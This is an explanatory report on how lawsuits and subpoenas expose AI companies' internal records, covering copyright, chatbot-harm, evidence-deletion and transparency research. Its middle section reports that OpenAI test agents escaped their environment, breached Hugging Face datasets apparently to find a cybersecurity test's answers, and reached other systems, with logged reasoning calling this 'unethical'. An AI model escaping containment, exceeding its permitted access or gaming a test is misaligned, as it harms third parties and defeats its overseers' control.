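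Similar messages hurt Anthropic far more. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another suit by authors, Judge William Alsup found that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. He quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on wanting to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully. By 2024 Anthropic had become "not so gung ho about" using pirated books "for legal reasons". Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then faced a trial over the library, with its own messages as evidence of willfulness.

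Anthropic settled in August 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. It had told the court that it was under "inordinate pressure" to settle because damages might reach $1 trillion. Damages of $150,000 for each of seven million copies would come to about that much. The messages about piracy were damaging in both cases, but they helped the authors get paid only in the case where the judge had already found the copying unlawful.

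The most recent disclosures come from a court filing by news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft, which became public on September 17, 2026 (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'*). The filing quotes Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, describing AI products as an "existential threat" to publishers and already "largely substitutive". It also quotes Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, calling the alleged copying "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions".

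Hecht's phrase got more attention than it deserves as evidence, because he is a scientist giving an opinion on a legal question. Turley's is more useful to the publishers because if ChatGPT replaces news articles for readers, it hurts the market for those articles, which counts against fair use. Both quotations come from the publishers' brief, and the publishers chose lines that help their case. Both are warnings of harm to other people, but the harm is to publishers' income.

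### Chatbots, suicide and violence

By late March 2026, OpenAI was fighting more than a dozen suits over deaths and other harms, according to *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Google and Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters, faced other suits. Some plaintiffs allege that chatbots helped people plan their suicides, and others allege that chatbots fed delusions. One suit against OpenAI concerns a murder-suicide by a man whose paranoia ChatGPT allegedly reinforced.

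The plaintiffs argue, as in the social media cases, that the companies designed a dangerous product to keep people using it. They may have less trouble with Section 230, because the companies' own software, not a user, writes the chatbots' replies.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first of these cases to attract wide attention. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's owner and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an abusive emotional and sexual relationship. Character.AI argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to accept that at such an early stage and let most of the suit go ahead. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury saw any evidence from discovery.

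In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a San Francisco court in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine blame ChatGPT for the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They found his conversations on his phone, so they did not need discovery to read them. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and advised him on methods. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Adam got around its safeguards in breach of its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

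The Raines also make two allegations that only OpenAI's records could prove. One is that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model into a week to get ahead of Google. Records of the launch decision would show whether anyone objected and who overruled them. The other is that OpenAI's automated filters flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and nobody intervened. If that is true, a court may have to decide whether a company knows something that its software detected but no employee read. The answer may not matter much for negligence, where it is enough that the company should have known, but it would matter more for punitive damages.

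Florida prosecutors have subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to hurt themselves or others, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). The subpoena is part of a criminal investigation that the state's attorney general opened over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had advised the suspect on weapons, timing and location. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given only factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. As with other investigative subpoenas, the public may not see the records unless prosecutors bring charges.

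After the suits began but before any verdict, Character.AI and OpenAI both added parental controls, and OpenAI set up a panel of health experts.

### Why so little concerns catastrophic risk

The suits that have opened AI companies' files came mainly from people with a lot of money at stake. Musk could pay for years of litigation against a competitor. Authors and publishers could pool thousands of claims, with a fixed minimum payment for each work if they won. Neither advantage guarantees success. Musk's xAI also sued OpenAI for allegedly stealing trade secrets, but a judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

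Plaintiffs can demand only what is relevant to their claims. An author can ask how OpenAI got her book, but she has no grounds to demand the company's tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Even Musk, who argued that safety was part of OpenAI's founding purpose, obtained mostly evidence about Altman's honesty and the company's structure. Testimony at the trial repeatedly returned to whether Altman and Musk were good managers and could be trusted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

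People can usually sue only after someone has been harmed, so they can rarely sue over an AI catastrophe that has not happened. Discovery is therefore slowest to reach the dangers that would be hardest to compensate for afterwards. The lack of alarming public documents about these dangers is weak evidence either way about whether companies have written any. The closest cases so far concern OpenAI agents that escaped their operators' control in 2026, which gave officials an actual failure to ask about.

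## What happened when officials sought OpenAI's records on its runaway agents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents got into five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

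Other incidents came to light over the following months. Agents had taken control of parts of OpenAI's own systems, and one had got into an Australian Medicare portal in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Ruberry's *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organizations to unauthorized activity by early October.

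On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released an independent one. Officials and campaigners also wanted to know what people at OpenAI had known before the attack and what they had decided to do about it. A newspaper got some of the company's internal messages about this before the officials and campaigners did.

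### The warning emails

On September 29, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) described emails that two employees had sent to top executives months before the agents escaped. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to an AI-generated summary that The Straits Times ran with the article.

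OpenAI's executives did answer the two employees, despite the newspaper's headline that OpenAI ignored them. For a plaintiff, an answer like this is more useful than silence because it shows that people with the power to delay the tests knew of the concern, and it gives their reason for going ahead. Exhibit 125, the Ford engineers' proposal to put off a fix for the Pinto, was strong evidence for the same reasons.

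How much the emails prove depends on their exact wording. Any lab probably gets many general requests for better monitoring, so one of those would be weaker evidence than a prediction that agents could break out and attack another company. The reporters saw the messages, but a court would want the whole exchange and a record of anything the executives did afterwards to improve monitoring.

The article could also help investigators. If they know that two particular emails exist, they can ask for them by description, and the company then has to produce them or explain why it won't.

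### The subpoena

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack when he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on September 30, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Separately, 15 states jointly demanded transparency from the company, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office).

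Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, nearly seven weeks after serving the subpoena. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had by then returned publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described selected incidents in general terms. If this list is complete, OpenAI had not handed over any internal messages.

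OpenAI did admit to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua.

That number is hard to interpret without details of each incident. A loss of control could mean that an agent briefly reached a web page it was not supposed to, or that it broke into another company. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide those details for "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

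OpenAI disputes the charge of stonewalling. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company has engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and will continue to share information (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also pointed to its technical report, the independent report, its notices to affected organizations and a new framework for disclosing further cases (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

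This reply does not address the specific accusation, which concerns records that OpenAI has not published. A company that writes its own report also chooses what goes into it. But the delay may have an ordinary explanation. Companies usually answer a broad subpoena in installments because their lawyers must first search many messages and remove the privileged ones, and seven weeks is not long for that. Readers would need to see the subpoena and the lawyers' letters about it to judge who is right.

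Investigative subpoenas can reach further than discovery, but if a company refuses or stalls, the attorney general has to ask a court to order it to comply.

### Two lawsuits over the same attack

A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI the day before Bonta served his subpoena. Its case and the state's are both in San Francisco Superior Court. They name the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, and rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

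| | LASST's suit | The state's suit |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | September 29, 2026 | November 16, 2026 |
| Main accusation | OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission | OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered it |
| Other law involved | California's computer crime law | Public nuisance |
| Orders sought | No unauthorized access to computers by OpenAI or its agents | An end to the alleged practices and to the danger they create |
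| Money sought | Legal fees, but no damages | Penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, refunds, and profits from the practices |

A public nuisance interferes with rights that a whole community shares. The state argues that OpenAI's tests put anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it ran tests under strict control and constant oversight.

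Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to prove only that a statement was likely to mislead, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. Internal records would still be valuable, because the state has to show what OpenAI's testing was really like. For now, the state's lawyers make their allegations on "information and belief", which means that the state believes them but does not know them first-hand.

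The state objects that OpenAI experiments with new models without the safeguards it puts on its public ones. This accusation is weaker than it sounds, because a test of hacking ability reveals little if the model refuses every request to hack. But without those safeguards, the company depends much more on isolating the test and monitoring it. The two employees reportedly worried about both.

The penalties could be trivial. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum total would be $400,000. The total would be much larger if the judge counted every misleading statement to every customer as a violation. In New Mexico, a jury counted thousands of violations by Meta, which brought the penalty to $375 million. A court order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to the company than the money.

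The nonprofit LASST faces more obstacles. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have suffered a loss of its own, and nobody hacked LASST. It says its staff diverted "dozens of hours of work" from other projects to brief regulators, other organizations and the public about the attack. This argument has some support from a 2023 case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna. The California Supreme Court held that diverting staff time to counter a threat to an organization's mission can count as such a loss, as long as the purpose was not merely to prepare a lawsuit.

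Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED that the group went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action. Hugging Face would have had a much simpler case and could have asked for damages.

LASST also relies on a California law in force since January 2026. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This takes away OpenAI's most obvious defense. But the law refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI can argue that it does not cover an attack on someone else. Even if OpenAI cannot use the autonomy defense, LASST must prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

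LASST's most specific evidence on that point is its allegation, according to Bot Mutiny, that OpenAI took an internal tool offline on July 5 because agents had compromised it, then resumed the tests on July 7, a few days before the attack. If this is true, OpenAI resumed the tests after someone there had noticed a serious problem. Internal messages could show who made that decision and what they had been told.

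The state alleges, more cautiously, that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. If OpenAI missed the signs, it was careless at most, but if it ignored them, it knew of the danger and went ahead. The public evidence does not yet show which happened.

OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit". In early December that suit was about two months old, and the state's was less than three weeks old. A third case could move faster. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, and on September 28 it asked for a temporary injunction to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.

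### The Federal Trade Commission

A spokesperson for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed on September 30 that the agency was conducting its own investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026).

On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, the agency's version of a subpoena. Each demand is more than 50 pages long, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article that relies on one unnamed source for the details. The FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Its lawyers can then compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew.

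The same source said the FTC planned to compel top executives to testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations later. These organizations may hold their own copies of messages from an AI company, which the company's lawyers cannot filter. Pusateri's complaint about being singled out is weaker here because the FTC is also investigating OpenAI's competitors. As with other agency investigations, the public may wait a long time for the results.

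### What could discovery add?

Now that the state has sued, it can use discovery as well as the subpoena. California's discovery rules apply, and they resemble the federal ones. A plaintiff can usually send its first demand for documents ten days after serving the lawsuit on the defendant. OpenAI can ask the judge to dismiss the case, but in California that does not automatically stop discovery.

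In principle, the subpoena could already cover most of what the state wants, but discovery puts more pressure on OpenAI to comply. If OpenAI disobeyed an order to produce documents, the judge could fine it, treat disputed facts as proven against it or, in an extreme case, enter judgment for the state. The state can also require OpenAI to admit or deny specific statements in writing, and it can question engineers and executives under oath.

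The most useful records would probably be these:

- the two employees' emails, the executives' replies, and any later messages about monitoring;
- internal reports on each of the 80 or more losses of control;
- messages about restarting the tests in July;
- logs of what the agents did and of the reasoning text they produced.

LASST quotes METR's finding that some agents described their conduct in their logged reasoning as "out of scope and unethical", which a jury might find damning. But METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. A log that no employee read at the time is better evidence of carelessness than of knowledge, like the automated flags in the Raine family's case.

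The two employees' emails are probably not privileged, because they were warnings to executives about how to run tests. Copying in a lawyer would not by itself have made them privileged.

OpenAI would have a stronger claim to withhold what it wrote after the attack. If its lawyers directed interviews with staff to prepare for lawsuits, privilege or work-product protection may cover the notes. The state could still ask the same employees what happened. OpenAI did not necessarily give up protection for the lawyers' notes and drafts behind its technical report by publishing the report.

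Privilege claims can be harder to test in California than in federal court, because a California judge generally may not read a disputed message between lawyer and client to decide whether it is privileged. The judge has to rely on the surrounding facts, such as who wrote to whom and why.

Even documents that OpenAI hands over may stay secret under a protective order. Companies often exaggerate the harm that publicity would do them, but OpenAI will have a better argument than most for keeping some of these records secret. A detailed account of how agents broke out of a test environment could help someone attack other systems.

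The state could receive its first internal documents within months if OpenAI cooperates, but the public will probably wait longer. Musk's suit against OpenAI took about two years to reach a jury, and the states' suit against Meta took nearly three to reach trial. Some records may become public earlier in court filings, as Meta's research did.

If *People v. OpenAI* takes two to three years to reach trial, the trial would begin between late 2028 and late 2029. By then OpenAI will almost certainly have replaced the models it was testing in 2026. The records could still lead to penalties or better rules, but too late to affect how OpenAI tests its next few models. Florida's request for a temporary injunction could have an earlier effect, because a judge can rule on it before discovery is complete.

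### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026, while these inquiries were under way, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. In a letter, the three said colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

Both accounts may be true. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting some safety research, for the same reason that it may want to keep details of the escapes out of court files. But other employees may not be able to tell whether their colleagues were fired for breaking a rule or for raising an alarm, and could become afraid either way. The letter's description of how other employees feel also comes from three people who had just been fired.

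Deciding between the two accounts requires knowing what information the researchers shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct by people who were not critical of it. A lawsuit over the dismissals could reveal this through discovery. If the researchers' contracts require private arbitration, they would probably get fewer documents, and the public might see none.

The three could also become witnesses in the existing cases if they know anything relevant about the tests. A confidentiality agreement generally does not excuse a former employee from answering questions under oath. OpenAI would probably attack their credibility, as Ford attacked Harley Copp's in *Grimshaw*, so they would need internal records to back up their testimony. The state says OpenAI has not yet handed over those records.

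## How does the prospect of disclosure change what employees write and keep?

Employees who expect a jury to read their messages one day may write more carefully, write less, or write somewhere else. Companies encourage this mainly by training staff in what not to write, having them copy lawyers into sensitive discussions, deleting records after a short time, and moving conversations to calls or ephemeral (self-deleting) messaging. Any of these practices can be legal and still keep a warning from someone who needs it.

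### Training staff in what not to write

In January 2008 General Motors (GM) held a training session for engineers on the causes of recalls. The slides, which the federal car safety regulator, NHTSA, attached to its *Consent Order* (2014), list 69 words and phrases to keep out of reports and presentations. The list includes lurid terms such as "deathtrap", "Hindenburg" and "rolling sarcophagus", but also ordinary engineering terms such as "defect", "failure", "problem" and "safety". Another slide replaces "problem" with "issue", "condition" or "matter", and says that a defective part "does not perform to design".

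CNNMoney's *"Deathtrap," "widowmaker," "rolling sarcophagus"* (2014) reported that GM said it objected to such words because they are "vague and non-descriptive". But GM also used the slides to warn engineers that outsiders could take a casual phrase out of context, and asked them to imagine their words in a major newspaper. The trainers' example was a DaimlerChrysler memo that lawyers had shown to a jury. Its writer had worried that a safety survey might give "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". GM presented the memo as a lesson in sticking to facts, but DaimlerChrysler had ignored the hypothesis, however the memo was worded.

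Some of the advice was good. An engineer can do little with "unbelievable engineering screw up" but can investigate a report that the wipers run for three or four seconds and then stop for seven or eight minutes. The slides also told engineers to make sure that someone dealt with every risk they identified.

Companies also have a fair complaint about loose speculation. An employee can type an exaggerated guess in seconds, and the company may later need days of testimony and a paid expert to explain it. The Boeing employee's remark about clowns and monkeys became notorious, although the employee was not reacting to the flight-control software behind the crashes.

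Discouraging the words "defect" and "safety" is harder to defend. A carmaker must notify the regulator within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety-related defect. An engineer who avoids both words cannot easily tell a superior that this duty may apply. David Friedman, then the regulator's acting head, said GM's engineers hesitated to send their superiors anything containing such words, according to the Washington Examiner's *GM recall investigation reveals banned words*. GM admitted reporting the ignition-switch defect late, paid the maximum penalty of $35 million, and agreed to "expressly disavow" this kind of advice in its new training.

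GM's engineers had decided years before 2008 that stalling was not a safety problem, so the word list cannot explain the early mistakes over the ignition switch. Anton Valukas, who investigated the delay for GM, found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. Nobody could trace this belief to an instruction. Employees may therefore censor themselves even without a written rule.

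Lawyers give similar advice about competition law, where a boast about crushing a rival can be evidence of an illegal purpose. In *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, Edelman, a longtime critic of Google, quotes a Google employee who wrote, "Let's not talk about markets and market share via email." Edelman has collected many such messages from court filings.

### Copying lawyers, deleting early and talking instead

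An employee who wants to keep an email out of a lawsuit may add a lawyer to it and mark it "privileged". The company's reviewers later see the lawyer's name and hold the email back. According to 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence*, Google's training told employees to do this by putting a lawyer in the "to" field, adding the label, and asking the lawyer a question.

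Labeling an email "privileged" does not make it so if nobody wanted legal advice. But the other side usually sees only the email's entry in a privilege log, and a judge may have to read disputed emails one by one, so even a bad claim can delay disclosure for months. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted marking emails as privileged only to show that they were confidential. The Justice Department said Google eventually changed the privilege claims on more than 40,000 documents, causing "administrative chaos" in the case.

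Short retention periods work differently, because they leave the company with nothing to hand over. A company may usually delete what it likes until a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. In 2005 the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction for obstructing an investigation into the failed energy company Enron, whose books it audited, by having documents shredded. The Court observed that many businesses adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that managers may ordinarily tell staff to follow them.

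Companies also delete records to save money and protect privacy. In a suit against Google, Texas and other states estimated that each relevant employee sent and received about 20,000 chat messages a year. For 200 employees, that makes 4 million messages a year. If each reviewer read 200 an hour, the review would take 20,000 hours, or about ten people working full time for a year. Keyword searches would greatly reduce the cost of review but not eliminate it.

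A company that keeps few records also has less to learn from. GM's investigators took years to find out that the ignition switch had changed. A short retention period can cause similar delays by deleting the email that explains a change. It can also delete evidence that would help the company defend itself, such as a message showing that managers took a warning seriously.

The law does not generally require employees to write down what they say on the phone, and a conversation that nobody records survives only in the participants' memories. Lawyers can question the participants under oath, but often only years later. According to Edelman, Google's co-founder Larry Page answered "I don't recall" 132 times in one deposition in the media company Viacom's copyright suit against Google.

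Courts treat self-deleting chats as written records, so a company must turn off auto-delete once it has a duty to preserve evidence. In January 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that their standard preservation letters would expressly cover ephemeral messaging.

Conversations that employees move to an outside app may still be subject to discovery. In The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI argued that it did not control its employees' direct messages on X, and that California law barred it from asking for access to their accounts. The judge still ordered some of the messages produced, according to SDNY Blog's *Magistrate Judge Wang*.

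### Google's deleted chats

Google combined all of these methods, and its case is the best documented. In September 2008 its general counsel, Kent Walker, sent employees a memo that mentioned "several significant legal and regulatory matters". Walker asked them to "think twice before you write about hot topics" and announced that chats would be "off the record" by default. The memo compared chats to phone calls and described the change as a way to discard trivial information.

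Google deleted off-the-record chats after 24 hours unless someone turned chat history on. Its "Communicate with Care" course taught employees that these chats were better than email for sensitive subjects because Google did not retain the chats.

The deletions became a legal problem once Google expected lawsuits. It put employees under legal holds but left automatic deletion on. Employees had to judge whether each chat might be relevant to a case and, if so, turn its history on. The states suing Google in Texas say it did not tell employees to do this until October 2021 and never checked whether they did.

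Many Google employees avoided keeping a record of their chats. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asked to have one group's setting changed to "history off". Another executive wrote, "ugh pl stop this chat, for some reason History is on". According to the Justice Department, one employee under a legal hold suggested starting a chat with history off and leaving out a colleague because he was also under a hold.

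The states' expert examined a log of 21,269 messages and calculated that Google had lost at least 87% of them. Google changed the default chat setting for employees under legal holds in February 2023, a week after the Justice Department said it would ask for sanctions. Afterward, the number of substantive chats preserved from two trial witnesses rose eightfold, according to the government. These figures come from Google's opponents, but Google had noted in its own analysis that people were more likely to discuss sensitive information with chat history off.

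Three federal judges considered the deletions. All of them criticized Google, but only one punished it.

Judge James Donato in San Francisco heard a suit by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, over Google's app store. After a hearing with witnesses, he found that Google had willfully failed to preserve relevant chats, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) later recounted. He made Google pay Epic's legal costs for raising the issue. At the end of the trial in December 2023, he told jurors that they had seen evidence of deliberate deletion and could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google, according to The Blaze's *Never seen anything so egregious*. Jurors were free to reject this permissive adverse inference, and Donato did not enter judgment against Google as a sanction. The jury found for Epic, but nobody knows how much the instruction affected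 the verdict.

Judge Amit Mehta in Washington heard the Justice Department's case over Google's search engine. He first said that he could not yet decide whether Google had meant to deprive the government of evidence, and demanded its legal hold notices and statements from 20 employees. In August 2024 he ruled that Google was an illegal monopolist. He imposed no sanction for the lost chats because he had reached that conclusion without presuming anything about them, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*. But he wrote that Google had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence".

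Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia heard a second Justice Department case against Google, over online advertising. At a hearing in August 2024 she called the Walker memo an "incredible smoking gun" and told Google that its history would damage its credibility. In April 2025 she ruled against Google in two of the three markets at issue. She criticized its "systemic disregard of the evidentiary rules" and its misuse of privilege, but declined to impose sanctions "at this juncture", according to IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google, Judge Finds Search Giant Monopolizes Certain* (2025). She added that nobody should take the lack of sanctions as approval.

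The difference is partly because Donato had a jury to instruct, while Mehta and Brinkema were deciding the facts themselves and had already found enough evidence against Google.

Google has denied mishandling evidence, as the Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* notes. The company argued that it had taken reasonable steps and that its opponents had shown neither specific intent nor any harm to their cases.

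Google lost all three cases, but the deletions may still have helped it. Mehta observed that the search case lacked the openly anticompetitive messages that the government had used against Microsoft a generation earlier. Google's employees may never have written any, or Google may have deleted them. A judge who finds enough other evidence has little need to draw an adverse inference from the deletions, and the losing company then faces no extra penalty for them. Other companies therefore have little reason to turn off automatic deletion.

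### The accusation against xAI

OpenAI made a similar accusation against Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2026. xAI and Musk's social network, X, had sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that a deal to build ChatGPT into iPhones unlawfully shut out competitors.

In its court filing, OpenAI (2026) relied mainly on a sworn statement from xAI's former finance chief, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said disappearing messages were the default at xAI. Senior leaders mostly used Signal until Musk began directing employees to X's own service, XChat. The finance chief said Musk set their messages to delete within a week, and executives chose shorter times for more sensitive subjects. He did not recall receiving a legal hold, although xAI and Musk were already suing OpenAI in another case.

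OpenAI asked xAI to admit or deny that xAI's executives used disappearing-message tools to discuss subjects relevant to the lawsuit. xAI first objected that the question was irrelevant, then denied the claim, saying it was not aware of any such messages. OpenAI replied that nobody could be aware of messages that had disappeared.

The witness now works for OpenAI, which is a reason for caution, but he gave his statement under oath and it fits an earlier finding. In Twitter's 2022 suit to make Musk complete his purchase of the company, a Delaware court concluded that people on Musk's side had probably let relevant Signal messages auto-delete.

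Much depends on when xAI's duty to keep its messages began. OpenAI points to June 2024, when Apple announced the deal and Musk attacked it in public. Musk did not threaten to sue Apple until August 2025, after the finance chief had left. If the duty began only then, the deletions the finance chief described came too early to violate it. OpenAI replies that a plaintiff knows it is planning to sue before anyone else does. The other lawsuit also required xAI to keep relevant records, and some of the same messages might have mattered in both cases.

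OpenAI accused xAI of destroying evidence in an antitrust case and asked for a ban on disappearing messages and an inspection by a neutral forensic expert, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accuses Musk's xAI of systematic evidence destruction in antitrust case*. The court had not ruled when 9to5Mac's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI* appeared. The case was still in discovery in June 2026, according to MacTech's *Judge nixes Elon Musk's attempt to keep his emails out of discovery* (2026), and the accusation was unproven.

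### Does the prospect of publication make people less candid?

Lawsuits like these show that some people hide some messages, but not how much candor companies lose overall, because warnings that employees decided not to write leave no record. The US Federal Reserve accidentally provided a better test.

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. Staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and members generally believed the staff then erased the tapes, but the staff had kept typed transcripts since 1976. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed this in October 1993 under pressure from Congress, and the committee agreed to publish the transcripts, old and new, after about five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought no full record would survive with what they said once they knew the public would read it.

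Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts to identify which members disagreed aloud with Greenspan's interest rate proposals. The transcripts show more disagreement than the official votes do, because members often voice a doubt and then vote with the chairman. After 1993, members became less willing to voice disagreement.

Because other things also changed in those years, including Greenspan's growing prestige, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared newer members with more experienced ones. Newer members have more to gain or lose from what the public thinks of them, so publication should affect them most. Changes that affected everybody equally would not alter the gap between the two groups.

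The three economists used software that sorts speech into topics by which words tend to occur together. They found that publication had both good and bad effects on the newer members. In the discussion of the state of the economy, these members covered more topics and cited more figures, which suggests that they prepared better. In the debate about what to do, they took less part in the back-and-forth and stayed closer to Greenspan's choice of topics.

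To see which effect was larger, the economists measured how much the topics one member raised came up later in what others said. Newer members became more influential by this measure after 1993, so the economists concluded that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss of open debate. This inference is reasonable, but a member can influence what a committee talks about without improving its decisions.

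Freedom-of-information laws give the public a right to request government records, and politicians often complain that these laws make officials afraid to write frankly. Tony Blair, whose government passed Britain's law, later made the same complaint. Researchers at University College London interviewed officials about the law's effects on central government (Hazell, Worthy and Glover, 2010) and then on English local councils. They found isolated examples of this chilling effect but little sign that it was general. Some officials worried more about being unable to justify a decision later without a record of it. A House of Commons committee reviewed the law in 2012 and heard former ministers and senior civil servants describe a chilling effect, but could not conclude with any certainty that one existed.

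Interviews are weaker evidence than the FOMC transcripts because officials may be reluctant to admit that they avoid keeping proper records, or may not notice their own habits changing.

Neither kind of evidence applies directly to companies. FOMC members knew that the public would eventually read everything they said in a meeting, whereas a company engineer knows that outsiders will probably never read her email, but that if they do, it may be because someone has died. FOMC members also couldn't avoid being recorded in meetings, while an employee can phone a colleague instead of writing. And officials have a professional duty to keep records, which most company employees don't have. The prospect of disclosure may therefore reduce written candor more in companies than in government.

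The FOMC results still help predict which writing will get worse. A formal test report may improve if its author expects a hostile reader, much as the newer members came with more data. Disagreement with the boss is more likely to be lost, and safety warnings often express such disagreement. Hansen and colleagues' finding also suggests that junior employees will change their behavior more than senior ones, because they have the most to fear. The size of these effects in companies is unknown.

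### Conversations with chatbots

Employees now ask AI tools questions they might once have asked a colleague in person, and the tools usually save the text. Two cases from early 2026 show how that text can become evidence.

Bradley Heppner, the defendant in *United States v. Heppner*, was a former company chairman accused of fraud. After learning he was under investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out possible defenses. Federal agents later seized about 30 documents containing the exchanges. His lawyers claimed privilege, partly because he had meant to discuss the documents with them.

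Judge Jed Rakoff rejected Heppner's claim in February 2026. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner could not expect his conversations with it to stay confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose them to others, including the government. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterward did not make them privileged. They were not protected work product either, because his lawyers had not asked him to prepare them. Rakoff suggested the answer might have been different if they had.

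Other judges have protected AI conversations. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, also decided in February 2026, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman hand over her exchanges with ChatGPT about her employment lawsuit. She was representing herself, so she was doing the work a lawyer would otherwise have done. The judge reasoned that AI programs are tools, not people, and that using one does not reveal a party's thinking to the opponent. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 decision in an authors' copyright suit, a California judge protected prompts that the authors' lawyers wrote while investigating the case.

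The three rulings can mostly be reconciled. *Tremblay* involved lawyers and *Warner* involved someone acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers but used Claude on his own initiative. Still, the reasoning conflicts in places. The federal rule on work product covers material a party prepares because of a lawsuit, and does not say a lawyer must have asked for it. No appeals court has settled the question.

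None of this helps an employee who discusses a danger with a chatbot in the ordinary course of work. If the engineer at the battery company had asked ChatGPT why one pack in forty was overheating, no lawsuit would have been in prospect and she would not have been seeking legal advice. The family's lawyers could obtain the exchange just as they could her email.

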